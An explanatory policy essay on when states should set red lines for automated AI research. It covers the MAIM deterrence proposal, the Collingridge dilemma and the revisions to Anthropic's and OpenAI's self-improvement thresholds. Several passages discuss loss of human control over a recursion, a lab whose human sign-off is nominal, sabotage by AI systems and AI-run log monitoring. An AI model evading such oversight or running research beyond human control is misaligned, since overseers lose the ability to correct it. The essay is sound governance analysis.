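# When to set a deterrence threshold for automated AI research

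## What would a state be deciding when it sets a threshold for automated AI research?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own AI systems for much of the research and engineering that produces new ones. This is usually called AI R&D automation. The systems write software, run experiments, check other systems' work and sometimes suggest what to study next. The degree of automation ranges from a researcher asking a chatbot to tidy up a script to AI systems doing all the work without people.

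Some strategists think the most advanced forms of automated AI research are dangerous enough that states should forbid them to one another, by force if necessary. A government that adopted this idea would have to set a threshold, meaning a defined level of capability, activity or resources that triggers a stated response. If the response is a threat against whoever crosses it, the threshold is a red line. The government would be deciding what to forbid, how to detect a breach, how to respond and when to commit itself. The timing is hard to decide because nobody has yet seen the forbidden development happen.

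### How much AI research do AI systems already do?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how research at the company, which makes the Claude models, is being automated in stages. From 2023 to 2025, staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted the results into a text editor. Coding agents (AI systems that act on a computer instead of only answering questions) then began to write and edit whole files, and by 2026 they were also running the code and delegating hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, AI systems would run the entire research cycle: pick a problem, design the experiment, interpret the result, train a better model and pass the work on to it. Anthropic calls this "closing the loop" and dates it "20XX?".

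The last stage of automation matters so much because any work left to people limits how fast the whole project can go. Suppose AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster than people could, while people do the rest at their old speed. The whole project then runs 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. If AI takes over 90% of the work and does it ten times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of about 5.3. Even an infinitely fast AI could not push that factor past ten, because the tenth of the work left to people would take as long as before. This limit disappears only when people do none of the work, and from then on computing power sets the pace. The formula is crude, since it treats research as a series of separate jobs, but Anthropic has already seen the effect, as its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude produces it. Once people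 are no longer part of the process, better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI sooner. Strategists worry about this feedback loop, though they disagree widely about how fast it would run.

The most detailed public figures on how close AI research is to being automated come from Anthropic. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, puts Claude's share of the company's code contributions for September at over 90%, a figure repeated in headlines such as LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Anthropic had explained its counting method a few months earlier, when it reported a share of over 80% for May. It traced which lines of code merged into its production software by staff had been written by Claude. Anthropic considers this method conservative because the tracing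 misses some of Claude's lines and because some of the remaining code wasn't typed by humans either. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

Code is only part of research, so Anthropic also used a broader measure from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates AI's role in each from 0 to 5. At 2 the AI assists. At 3 it does large chunks under close direction. At 4 it "leads," meaning it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the output. It is autonomous only at 5, with little or no human involvement.

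Anthropic applied the scale to its own work, with its own models as the raters, and published the result in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. (A Reuters story, KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, gives the starting point as 1% in March.) AI collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously. This figure is separate from the 90% figure for code, and neither means that AI does 90% of the research.

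A third measure is speed. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined Anthropic from August to October with access to internal data and staff interviews, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Globaia's summary gives METR's central estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that the company was developing AI twice as quickly as a year ago, omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks. METR guesses that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the speed-up, mostly by helping researchers. It found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic researchers described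 "signs of life".

Most of what people still do in AI research is choose the problems and decide how to score the results. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

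Anthropic also tested judgment more directly by asking its models for a better next step at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a research session down a wrong path. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the suggestion of the best model in November 2025 to the human's choice 51% of the time. By April 2026 the figure was 64%. On 127 other moments, where the human had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. So in spring 2026 the models' judgment still trailed the researchers', but the gap was narrowing.

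A government that wants to act on numbers like these would depend on AI companies to release them. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. A foreign ministry would therefore have less evidence than METR did. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", and too thin to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

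### What does a red line do?

A state deters a rival by announcing a line and threatening a response severe enough that the rival prefers not to cross it. The state hopes never to carry out the threat. In the standoff over Taiwan, for example, the United States leaves its exact intentions vague, but the implied line is a large-scale Chinese attack on the island, and the implied response is military intervention along with severe economic damage.

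A state can deter a rival in two ways. Deterrence by denial makes the rival's action less likely to succeed, for instance by arming an ally so well that an invasion would probably fail. Deterrence by punishment threatens to leave the rival worse off even if it succeeds, such as by imposing economic sanctions. Strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to lead to escalation. But denial requires the deterring state to be able to make failure nearly certain, because a rival may ignore a threat that would only slow it down.

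Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed applying this logic to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They worry that a state racing to build superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could either lose control of it and put everyone at risk, or keep control and acquire weapons that leave its rivals at its mercy. They concluded that states would sabotage such a project rather than wait for the outcome, and they called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

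The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any attack brings a devastating reply. But MAIM is mainly a threat of denial, in which a state strikes before a rival's project matures rather than retaliating after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compared it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

The response escalates in steps, from covert operations, such as quietly degrading a training run (the long computation that produces a model), to overt cyberattacks, then physical strikes on datacentres, and finally broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. At that last step, the aim shifts from denying the rival advanced AI to punishing it. Escalating gradually gives the rival chances to back down, and it suits an attacker who does not know how well the milder measures will work. Hendrycks and colleagues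 want states to tell each other about the steps in advance, build datacentres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what goes on inside them.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose an intelligence recursion as the trigger, which they define as "fully autonomous AI research and development, distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D". They chose it partly because it could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had objected that the United States and China are only months apart in AI, so neither could pull far ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a state whose research ran at machine speed might do so anyway. Humans would also oversee little of a recursion and could lose control of it, which would alarm even the racing state's allies. Finally, Hendrycks expected outsiders to be able to notice a recursion, since he pictured thousands of AIs working for months.

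By that definition, nothing Anthropic reported for August 2026 would count, because Claude was not fully autonomous anywhere. Yet according to KSL, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time that month. The difference between this and a recursion is how much the people around those agents still decide, which another country would find much harder to observe than a large datacentre.

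### Seven conditions for the threat to work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants states to prevent advanced AI development altogether, published a critique of MAIM a month after the proposal appeared. *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out seven conditions that successful deterrence has to meet, the first three of which concern the red line.

1. *Red line:* the rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the line.
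2. *Red line:* the deterring state can detect a crossing.
3. *Red line:* the deterring state can make clear to the rival where the line lies.
4. The rival believes that the deterring state has the means to carry out its threat.
5. The rival believes that it has the will, whatever the costs to itself.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival could gain.
7. The rival's leaders respond to costs and benefits at all.

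MIRI doubted that MAIM meets the last four. A developer whose training run has been sabotaged can restart from a saved copy, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably hit only 11% of those it could have reached. If sabotage only delays a project, and success could bring world dominance, a determined state may accept the damage. The deterring state would then have to escalate to punishment, which is dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that deterrence can be useful without stopping a project outright, because a rival that has to harden its datacentres against attack has fewer resources for research. Choosing a different date for the threshold would do little to settle this serious dispute about whether MAIM can work.

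Whether a red line meets its conditions depends heavily on how early it is drawn. One condition is that the rival cannot reach the danger without crossing the line. A line drawn at a recursion meets this condition in the narrow sense, but MIRI objected that it is as late as a line can be, with almost no distance between permitted software work and a decisive advantage. An earlier line would cover products that nobody set out to ban, because AI abilities advance together and a model trained to be a better programmer also becomes better at AI research.

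Moving the threshold to an earlier capability does not make it easier to detect when a rival crosses it. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, and they can extend a model's abilities well after training it. A foreign government has to rely on spies to learn what the models can do. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that the threat of sabotage would push rivals into accepting inspections, but MIRI pointed out that this is circular, because the threat depends on a threshold the state can monitor, and the state needs inspections to monitor it.

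A clear line is hard to draw because automation grows steadily, so a rival can advance in steps too small to justify a response, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. Claude went from leading under 1% of the work to leading 26% of it in six months, and no single week offered an obvious point at which to object. The rating also depends on the rater, and Epoch AI called its own scores "quite subjective". Epoch AI's researchers do not know which tasks AI would have to take over before the feedback loop took off, and they say future systems might improve in ways that look nothing like human research. A threshold based on today's list of tasks could therefore miss the event it was meant to catch.

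A state would be deciding when to set the threshold, given that nobody has observed a full recursion. Waiting would bring better knowledge, but the obvious source of that knowledge is a recursion already under way, and by then a response may come too late. David Collingridge described this problem for technology in general in 1980.

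## What is the Collingridge dilemma, and does it fit deterrence?

Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in Britain, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must still be able to change the technology. Collingridge thought these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. He called this the dilemma of control, and it rests on two premises.

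- *Knowledge:* while a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its social consequences to justify controlling it.
- *Control:* by the time the consequences are plain, control has become "costly and slow".

Collingridge's main example was the car, and Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, people could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the drain on non-renewable resources. Decades later the harm was obvious, but changing the car meant changing the many other technologies that had grown up around it. Collingridge called this growing dependence entrenchment. His other examples included nuclear power and the main sources of air and water pollution. He was vague about what counts as "early" and "late", as Liebert and Schmidt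 (2010) note in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, so his book gives little direct help to a government choosing a date.

### Decisions that are easy to undo

Collingridge thought better forecasting could not resolve the dilemma. He argued that people who steer a new technology are deciding under ignorance, meaning they cannot list all the possible outcomes, let alone say how likely each one is. In his view, they therefore cannot do what many decision theorists recommend, which is to assign a probability to each possible outcome and choose the option with the best expected result. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people can never fully justify a decision and can only look for its errors.

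So Collingridge worked on the control premise instead. If mistakes are bound to happen, he reasoned, people should make sure they can fix them. He called a decision corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the damage is small and quick to undo. He considered this equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open. He also wanted people to keep monitoring a decision for errors after making it.

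Electricity supply is an example of what Collingridge meant. A country with many small power stations can drop a bad design without much loss, unlike one that relies on a few huge stations. When nobody knows what a correction would cost, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs. In later work he listed the signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated high-rise buildings, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. The datacentres used to train AI models would also fit this description well.

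Writers who cite Collingridge often describe the dilemma and leave out his remedy. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that the literature on responsible innovation cites him often but engages little with his arguments. Some authors do discuss corrigibility, but fewer mention his account of why people fail to correct mistakes they could see. He attributed this to competition, the scale of projects and experts who defend the technology they are attached to. Writing about AI still uses the short version. *Architecture Without an Architect? (2026)*, a review of a book on global AI governance, reduces the dilemma to a choice between acting early, which is easy but uncertain, and acting later, which is better informed but costs more. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights (2025)* does add that Collingridge never claimed the dilemma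 was insurmountable.

Keeping a technology easy to correct takes resources, though, and Croy doubts that anyone can work out how much to commit. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have set aside money to monitor it either. He also thinks a less flexible course can be just as reasonable when time is short, as in the race to the moon or the search for a cure for AIDS. A government racing a rival to build advanced AI would surely say the same. Croy still values corrigibility, but he argues that it requires some ability to predict, which people usually have to a degree. His more modest advice is to always include some easily corrected options among those under development.

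### Which risks have people managed to control?

Societies have controlled some dangerous technologies, though the dilemma, taken literally, implies that they never can. In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (UCLA Law Review, about 2016), Parson reviewed several decades of environmental and safety regulation to see where the dilemma had been a serious obstacle. For each kind of risk, he asked how much people knew about it and how much power they had over it. He found three kinds that societies had managed fairly well and three that had been much harder to manage.

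| Managed | Kind of risk | Examples | What helped or got in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | New technology that causes harm in a familiar way | Air pollutants from combustion, industrial waste | The chemistry is familiar even when the machine is new |
| Well | Complex systems with precaution built in | Civil nuclear power, aviation | Few or standardised facilities, layers of backup, wide agreement on strict control |
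| Well | Research that might itself cause a catastrophe | Early gene-splicing, experiments that make flu viruses spread more easily, particle colliders | Funders can impose conditions or a pause, and the researchers know one another |
| Badly | A newly discovered way of causing harm | Smog, ozone loss, acid rain | The science is unsettled and industries already depend on the product |
| Badly | Harm that depends on how people respond | Smartphones, climate engineering, genetic enhancement of children | Uses are hard to foresee, and controls have to reach behaviour |
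| Badly | Loosely defined technology | Cloning, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, AI | One name covers many activities, and small changes get round a fixed rule |

Nuclear power is the most awkward case for Collingridge, because he thought it showed his dilemma most strongly, while Parson counts its operating record as a success. By Parson's figures, radiation from Three Mile Island, the worst American reactor accident, is projected to kill no one. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident, and he uses an estimate of about 4,000 later cancer deaths. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Engineers could not calculate every way a reactor might fail, but they could build in several layers of protection, and nobody in politics seriously opposed strict safety rules.

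He does not extend that verdict to everything nuclear, and he lists the diversion of nuclear material to weapons among the most serious risks still unresolved. Of the nuclear risks, this is the most like deterrence over AI, because it involves states that may want the dangerous technology.

Automated AI research has features of all three kinds of technology that people have managed badly. Parson lists AI among the loosely defined technologies, and the term "AI research" is loose too, covering everything from fixing a script to designing a new model. He notes that scientists easily got round clumsy laws against cloning and stem-cell research by making incremental advances, and AI developers could get round a badly worded red line in the same way. A runaway feedback loop could also cause harm in a way nobody has yet observed, and how dangerous it became would depend partly on how rival states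 reacted.

The comparison with gene-splicing is hopeful, because the danger from automated AI research would also arise inside the research, and Parson found research unusually easy to control. But his reasons do not carry over well to AI. Public funders could attach conditions to biologists' grants, whereas the leading AI companies can raise private money, and no American agency can attach conditions to a Chinese laboratory's work. The research cases may also be weaker evidence than they seem, since Parson allows that scientists who went ahead with gene-splicing and collider experiments may have taken a reckless gamble and been lucky.

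When waiting to learn more about a risk would be too dangerous, he recommends acting before the risk is well understood. He argues that governments should be willing to overregulate, and to restrict research itself where necessary, provided that regulators can later tighten or loosen the rules. This is close to Collingridge's remedy, but it assumes that the government has authority over the people it regulates.

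### What changes when the controller is a rival state?

Collingridge's knowledge premise fits deterrence over AI research, though more loosely than the quotation suggests. Nobody in 1908 had a list of the car's future harms, but strategists have already named the development they fear, an intelligence recursion, and described how it might happen. They don't know how much automation would set off a fast feedback loop, or whether any amount would. This ignorance is narrower than the kind Collingridge had in mind and closer to Croy's middle ground, where people can make some predictions and ought to find out how far to trust them.

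The control premise fits less well. Entrenchment builds up over years, as people and industries come to depend on a technology. A recursion that a rival had started in secret last month would have no customers or dependent industries. The deterring state could still lose control, because the rival's research might move faster than the state's spies could report and its leaders could decide. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals (2026)* separates the two difficulties. It associates Collingridge with entrenchment and uses "the pacing problem" for the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Deterrence over AI research mainly faces a pacing problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)* describes a severe case, in which a little extra training on existing models would be enough to reach a dangerous capability and other states would find it very hard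 to get early warning.

The two problems need different remedies. Building a technology in small units and keeping alternatives available helps people avoid depending on something they may later regret. These measures don't help a government that would learn of a recursion too late. It needs faster detection, a faster response or an earlier threshold.

Entrenchment still matters for lines drawn at a low level of automation. Leading AI companies such as Anthropic already rely on AI to write most of their code, so a rule against AI-written code would now take away a tool they use every day, unlike in 2023. The longer states wait, the more kinds of automation become too useful to forbid. Full recursion has no users to defend it until somebody starts it. Delay therefore makes lines at low levels of automation politically infeasible and leaves less time to enforce lines at high levels.

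A bigger mismatch is in who does the controlling. Liebert and Schmidt point out that Collingridge pictured an outside controller with centralised power to pass and implement laws. A deterring state can only threaten its rival, and the rival can prepare for the threat. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* considers what happens if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. Only the threat of ballistic missiles would be left, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation". A deterring state could therefore lose control because its rival took the threat seriously, rather than because people grew attached to the technology, as in Collingridge's cases.

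The window for sabotage may also be narrow. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, security at the main AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep AI from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for states to watch and sabotage one another. This undermines the idea that acting early is easy. A government can easily regulate a young industry because it has few defenders, but a rival state can retaliate from the first day.

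Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge counted competition, including competition between nation-states, among the obstacles to correcting a technology, because competitors settle on one path and stop looking critically at the alternatives. He thought rivalry made technology harder to control, whereas deterrence depends on rivalry.

Collingridge's remedy is the hardest part to transfer, because it needs decisions to be corrigible, meaning that mistakes can be found and corrected without much harm. Neither of the mistakes a state could make here meets that condition. If it sabotages a project that was in fact ordinary, human-directed research, it may never discover the error, since a wrecked training run does not show what the finished model could have done. The damage is small if the state only slowed down a computation, but if it bombed a datacentre, the most extreme action Hendrycks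 and colleagues describe, it may have started a war. If it instead leaves a real recursion alone, it would probably discover the mistake sooner or later, but perhaps only after the rival had become too powerful to stop.

MAIM also deters partly because a conflict might escalate beyond anyone's control. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* lists "the risk of uncontrollable escalation" among the things that sustain MAIM. States that rely on that risk cannot also promise to keep their mistakes small.

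Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to threaten sabotage with or without agreed rules, and they want stabilizing measures to turn those threats into a system of deterrence. If the system works, no state has to carry out its threat, so there are no mistaken attacks. This is a good argument for having some threshold but a weaker argument for any particular choice, because a badly placed threshold could still lead states to sabotage a harmless project or to hold back when sabotage was needed.

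Part of Collingridge's remedy still applies if one separates announcing a threshold from enforcing it. Until a rival crosses the line, a government can admit that it drew the line in the wrong place and redraw it. It may lose some credibility, but it destroys nothing, whereas an attack on a datacentre cannot be undone. The case for deciding under ignorance is therefore much stronger for the wording of a threshold than for the response attached to it, and a government that is unsure of the wording has a reason to start with the mildest response.

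### What do AI researchers think of red lines?

Some of the people who build these systems see the same timing problem. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the researchers were split on red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments.

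Participant 10, who used to work at a leading AI company, described both sides of the dilemma, saying that red lines set too early could hold back beneficial development and that those set too late are "useless when you actually need them". Participant 4, a research scientist at a leading company, worried more about setting them too early. AI might reach any threshold chosen now without much happening, and the rule would then look "pretty silly" and might have banned useful progress.

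Events since the interviews only partly support Participant 4. If a red line had been drawn in autumn 2025 at the point where AI writes most of a company's code, Anthropic would have crossed it by the following May, with people still choosing the research problems. But METR later attributed most of a rough doubling in the company's pace to AI, so the crossing would not have been trivial.

Other participants doubted that better timing would be enough. Participant 24, a forecasting researcher, thought that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the abstract danger people are worried about. For example, a benchmark score is easy to check, but a model could reach the required score without being able to run a research programme. Participant 5 expected verification to be "a nightmare". Participant 8 called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".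 A crude rule does have the advantage that everyone can see what it requires.

Almost all the researchers liked the idea of more transparency, and five clearly preferred it to rigid thresholds, often before the interviewer raised the comparison. Participant 25 wanted mandatory reporting and monitoring so that people could make informed decisions as the technology developed. Transparency is the proposal from the interviews closest to Collingridge's own advice, though it depends on companies and governments being willing to report.

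The sample is small and probably unrepresentative. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited. They found ten of the 25 through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations, and seven because they had published on AI systems that help with research or on intelligence explosions. People with strong views were presumably more likely to accept. One author alone devised the categories for sorting the answers. Claude classified each transcript for the chart of views on red lines, which leaves out anyone without a clear position. Field and colleagues make no claim about what AI researchers in general believe.

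The interviews also covered only part of the problem. The list of questions includes an optional one about an international treaty against AI systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously, but none about states threatening to sabotage one another. None of the 25 interviewees worked in diplomacy or defence.

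## What goes wrong when a threshold is fixed early, and what has gone wrong so far?

A state that draws its red line before anyone has seen an intelligence recursion can measure the wrong quantity, set the wrong level, or use wording that later events make ambiguous.

Choosing the quantity is hard because nobody can measure the danger itself. A government has to pick a proxy, something measurable that tends to rise with the danger. The two can diverge, as they already have at Anthropic, where AI writes most of the code but people still choose the research problems. A proxy can also stop rising while the danger keeps growing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary on the company document of that name, models now do so well on Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research that a stronger model would barely score higher.

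Even after choosing the right quantity to measure, a company still has to choose a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose to track how much AI speeds up AI progress, but Anthropic set its threshold at twice the normal pace and OpenAI at five times. Neither company had a past case of recursive self-improvement to calibrate against.

A threshold's wording goes wrong when the technology develops in a way the drafters did not expect. Hendrycks and Khoja's trigger is "fully autonomous" AI research. Suppose a laboratory uses thousands of AI systems as researchers and has one employee approve their plans each morning without reading them. The laboratory could claim that its research is not fully autonomous, its rival could claim that it is, and the definition would not settle the argument.

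A company that makes one of these mistakes can publish a new version of its policy, but a state that has attached a threat to the threshold faces worse consequences. If a rival's harmless project crosses the threshold, the state must either attack and risk a war over nothing, or do nothing and risk that the rival takes its next threat less seriously. If the rival complies by giving up the project, everyone loses whatever the research would have produced, and nobody finds out how much that was. If the threshold is too high, the state stands by while its rival approaches the danger, because the rival hasn't crossed it. Ambiguous wording can lead to any of these outcomes, and a rival may also cross the threshold while believing that it has complied.

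### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written thresholds for automated AI research into their safety policies, so we can see how early wording holds up, though this is only partial evidence about threats between states. A company can rewrite its own limit at any time and earns money by continuing its research, so it has a reason to prefer a high or vague line. A state threatening a rival is tempted to set a strict line, because the rival bears most of the burden. The companies' difficulties in defining and measuring their thresholds should carry over better to states. Companies can read their own records and question their own staff, and a foreign intelligence agency would probably find the same job harder.

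Anthropic's record is the easiest to follow, because the company explains its revisions in a changelog.

| Version of the policy | What would count as crossing | Why Anthropic changed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | 50% overall success on tasks that a model would need to copy itself and survive without help | First version |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Automating an entry-level researcher's job, or two average years of AI progress in one | The 2023 abilities no longer seemed to call for stricter safeguards |
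| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two tests, now as separate thresholds | To match each threshold with its own safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | General rewrite of the policy |
| 3.1, April 2026 | AI able to replace all research staff at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace expected without AI | Readers found two meanings in version 3.0 |
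| 3.4, July 2026 | As in April, but the pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic sustained before AI helped much | A steady or slowing pace could have met the April test |

Anthropic (2023) expected its first policy to need changing. The policy was organised around AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic defined only the next level up, because definitions for all the later ones "would almost certainly not stand the test of time", and promised to define each further level before reaching the one below it. It dropped that promise in March 2025, saying that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat steps.

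The 2023 trigger turned out to be too low. In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic concluded that self-copying abilities at the levels it had first considered did not warrant the stricter safeguards. Reaching those levels would now prompt more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. This was a reasonable placeholder for a company, since at worst it could have caused unnecessary security or delayed a model. A state that had threatened sabotage at the same level would have been menacing its rivals over abilities that Anthropic soon judged less worrying.

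The 2024 version also contained Anthropic's first threshold for AI research itself. An AI system could cross it by doing all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely, or by causing "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic defined the acceleration in terms of effective training compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. It multiplied three yearly growth factors for 2018 to 2024: 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training run. The product is about 35, so two average years of progress in one year would be a factor of 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. But the last factor was an "informal estimate". If Anthropic had guessed 2, the threshold would have been about 550, and if it had guessed 4, about 2,200. If a red line used such a number, that fourfold range might decide whether to attack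 a datacentre.

The entry-level test became harder to apply as models got closer to it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well short of it. That default makes sense when the response is better security, but not when the response is sabotage by a state, because uncertainty alone would then justify an attack. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it launched an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised a report on sabotage risk for every future model clearly stronger than that one, so that its precautions would not rest on such judgments alone.

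METR then checked Anthropic's February argument that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR found, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. By then, Anthropic had rewritten its policy, dropping the entry-level threshold two weeks after the Opus announcement and putting sabotage by AI systems in a category of its own.

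The clearest case of ambiguous wording is in version 3.0, the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which placed the threshold where a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Five weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified that it meant the pace of progress.

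The two meanings differ widely. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic, estimated how much faster researchers must work to double overall progress. Progress comes from bigger training runs and better methods, so if AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. She widened this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

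Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally, which means the rate of discovery grows only with the square root of labour. Going 2 to 3 times faster then takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Because the easy discoveries run out sooner at the higher pace, she estimated that the speed-up needed by now is about 10 times. She calls this very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

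Before any allowance for easy discoveries running out, Cotra's model implies that doubling researchers' productivity would speed up discovery by a factor of about 1.4 and overall progress by only 20 to 30%. So a company could cross the threshold as measured by researchers' productivity while falling far short of it as measured by overall progress. If a state had issued a threat in the February wording, it and its rival could have disagreed by a factor of five about how much faster researchers had to become to cross the threshold, without either of them cheating.

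Anthropic changed the threshold again in July, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was in force when the company declared the threshold met in November. The threshold can be met in two ways. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. Or Anthropic could "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which overall AI capabilities improve. The doubling counts only if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.

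The July revision changed the baseline for the doubling. In April, Anthropic had compared progress with the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to research. If a company's progress would have slowed by half as good ideas ran out, but AI kept it steady, that would have counted as a doubling, even though a graph of the company's results would show nothing unusual. Anthropic decided that such a case should not count, because the steady trend might continue. Since July, progress must also be twice as fast as the best pace Anthropic sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

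This change made the threshold harder to meet, and it took effect a week before the cut-off date for Anthropic's next risk report. It does not look like an evasion, because the reasoning is sound and the company later declared the threshold met. But if a state amended a threshold at such a moment, its rivals would find it very hard to tell whether the change was an evasion.

Anthropic also softened its planned response. In 2023 it promised to pause training whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. At the automated-research threshold, it plans to pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and have AI systems search the logs for trouble, check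 its models' behaviour systematically, and have at least one outsider review its risk reports. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, counts pursuing the relevant goals in Anthropic's public safety roadmap among the company's unconditional commitments, but Anthropic wrote that the goals themselves are "not hard commitments".

Anthropic would still delay development if, for example, it had a clear lead, or strong evidence that every competitor with comparable models could make a strong case that those models were safe. Holden Karnofsky, giving his personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected some people to be upset by the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast", and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The 2024 version had a footnote allowing weaker safeguards if another developer went ahead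 without equivalent ones. Still, competition led Anthropic to weaken a promise that applied only to itself, and a state asked to hold back for a rival's sake would face the same pressure.

### OpenAI's fivefold threshold

OpenAI chose a higher level and a harsher response. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, a beta published in December 2023, barred further development of any model that still scored above "high" risk with safeguards in place. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the document that month in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, but thought the "critical" levels above that cut-off were too high, adding that "if you get this wrong all could be lost".

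The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, made AI self-improvement one of three areas that the company tracks, along with cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities. In May 2026, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticized this version's "Critical" level. A model reaches that level if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or if it produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months" (OpenAI's example of the shortened time is four weeks). If a model reached the level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

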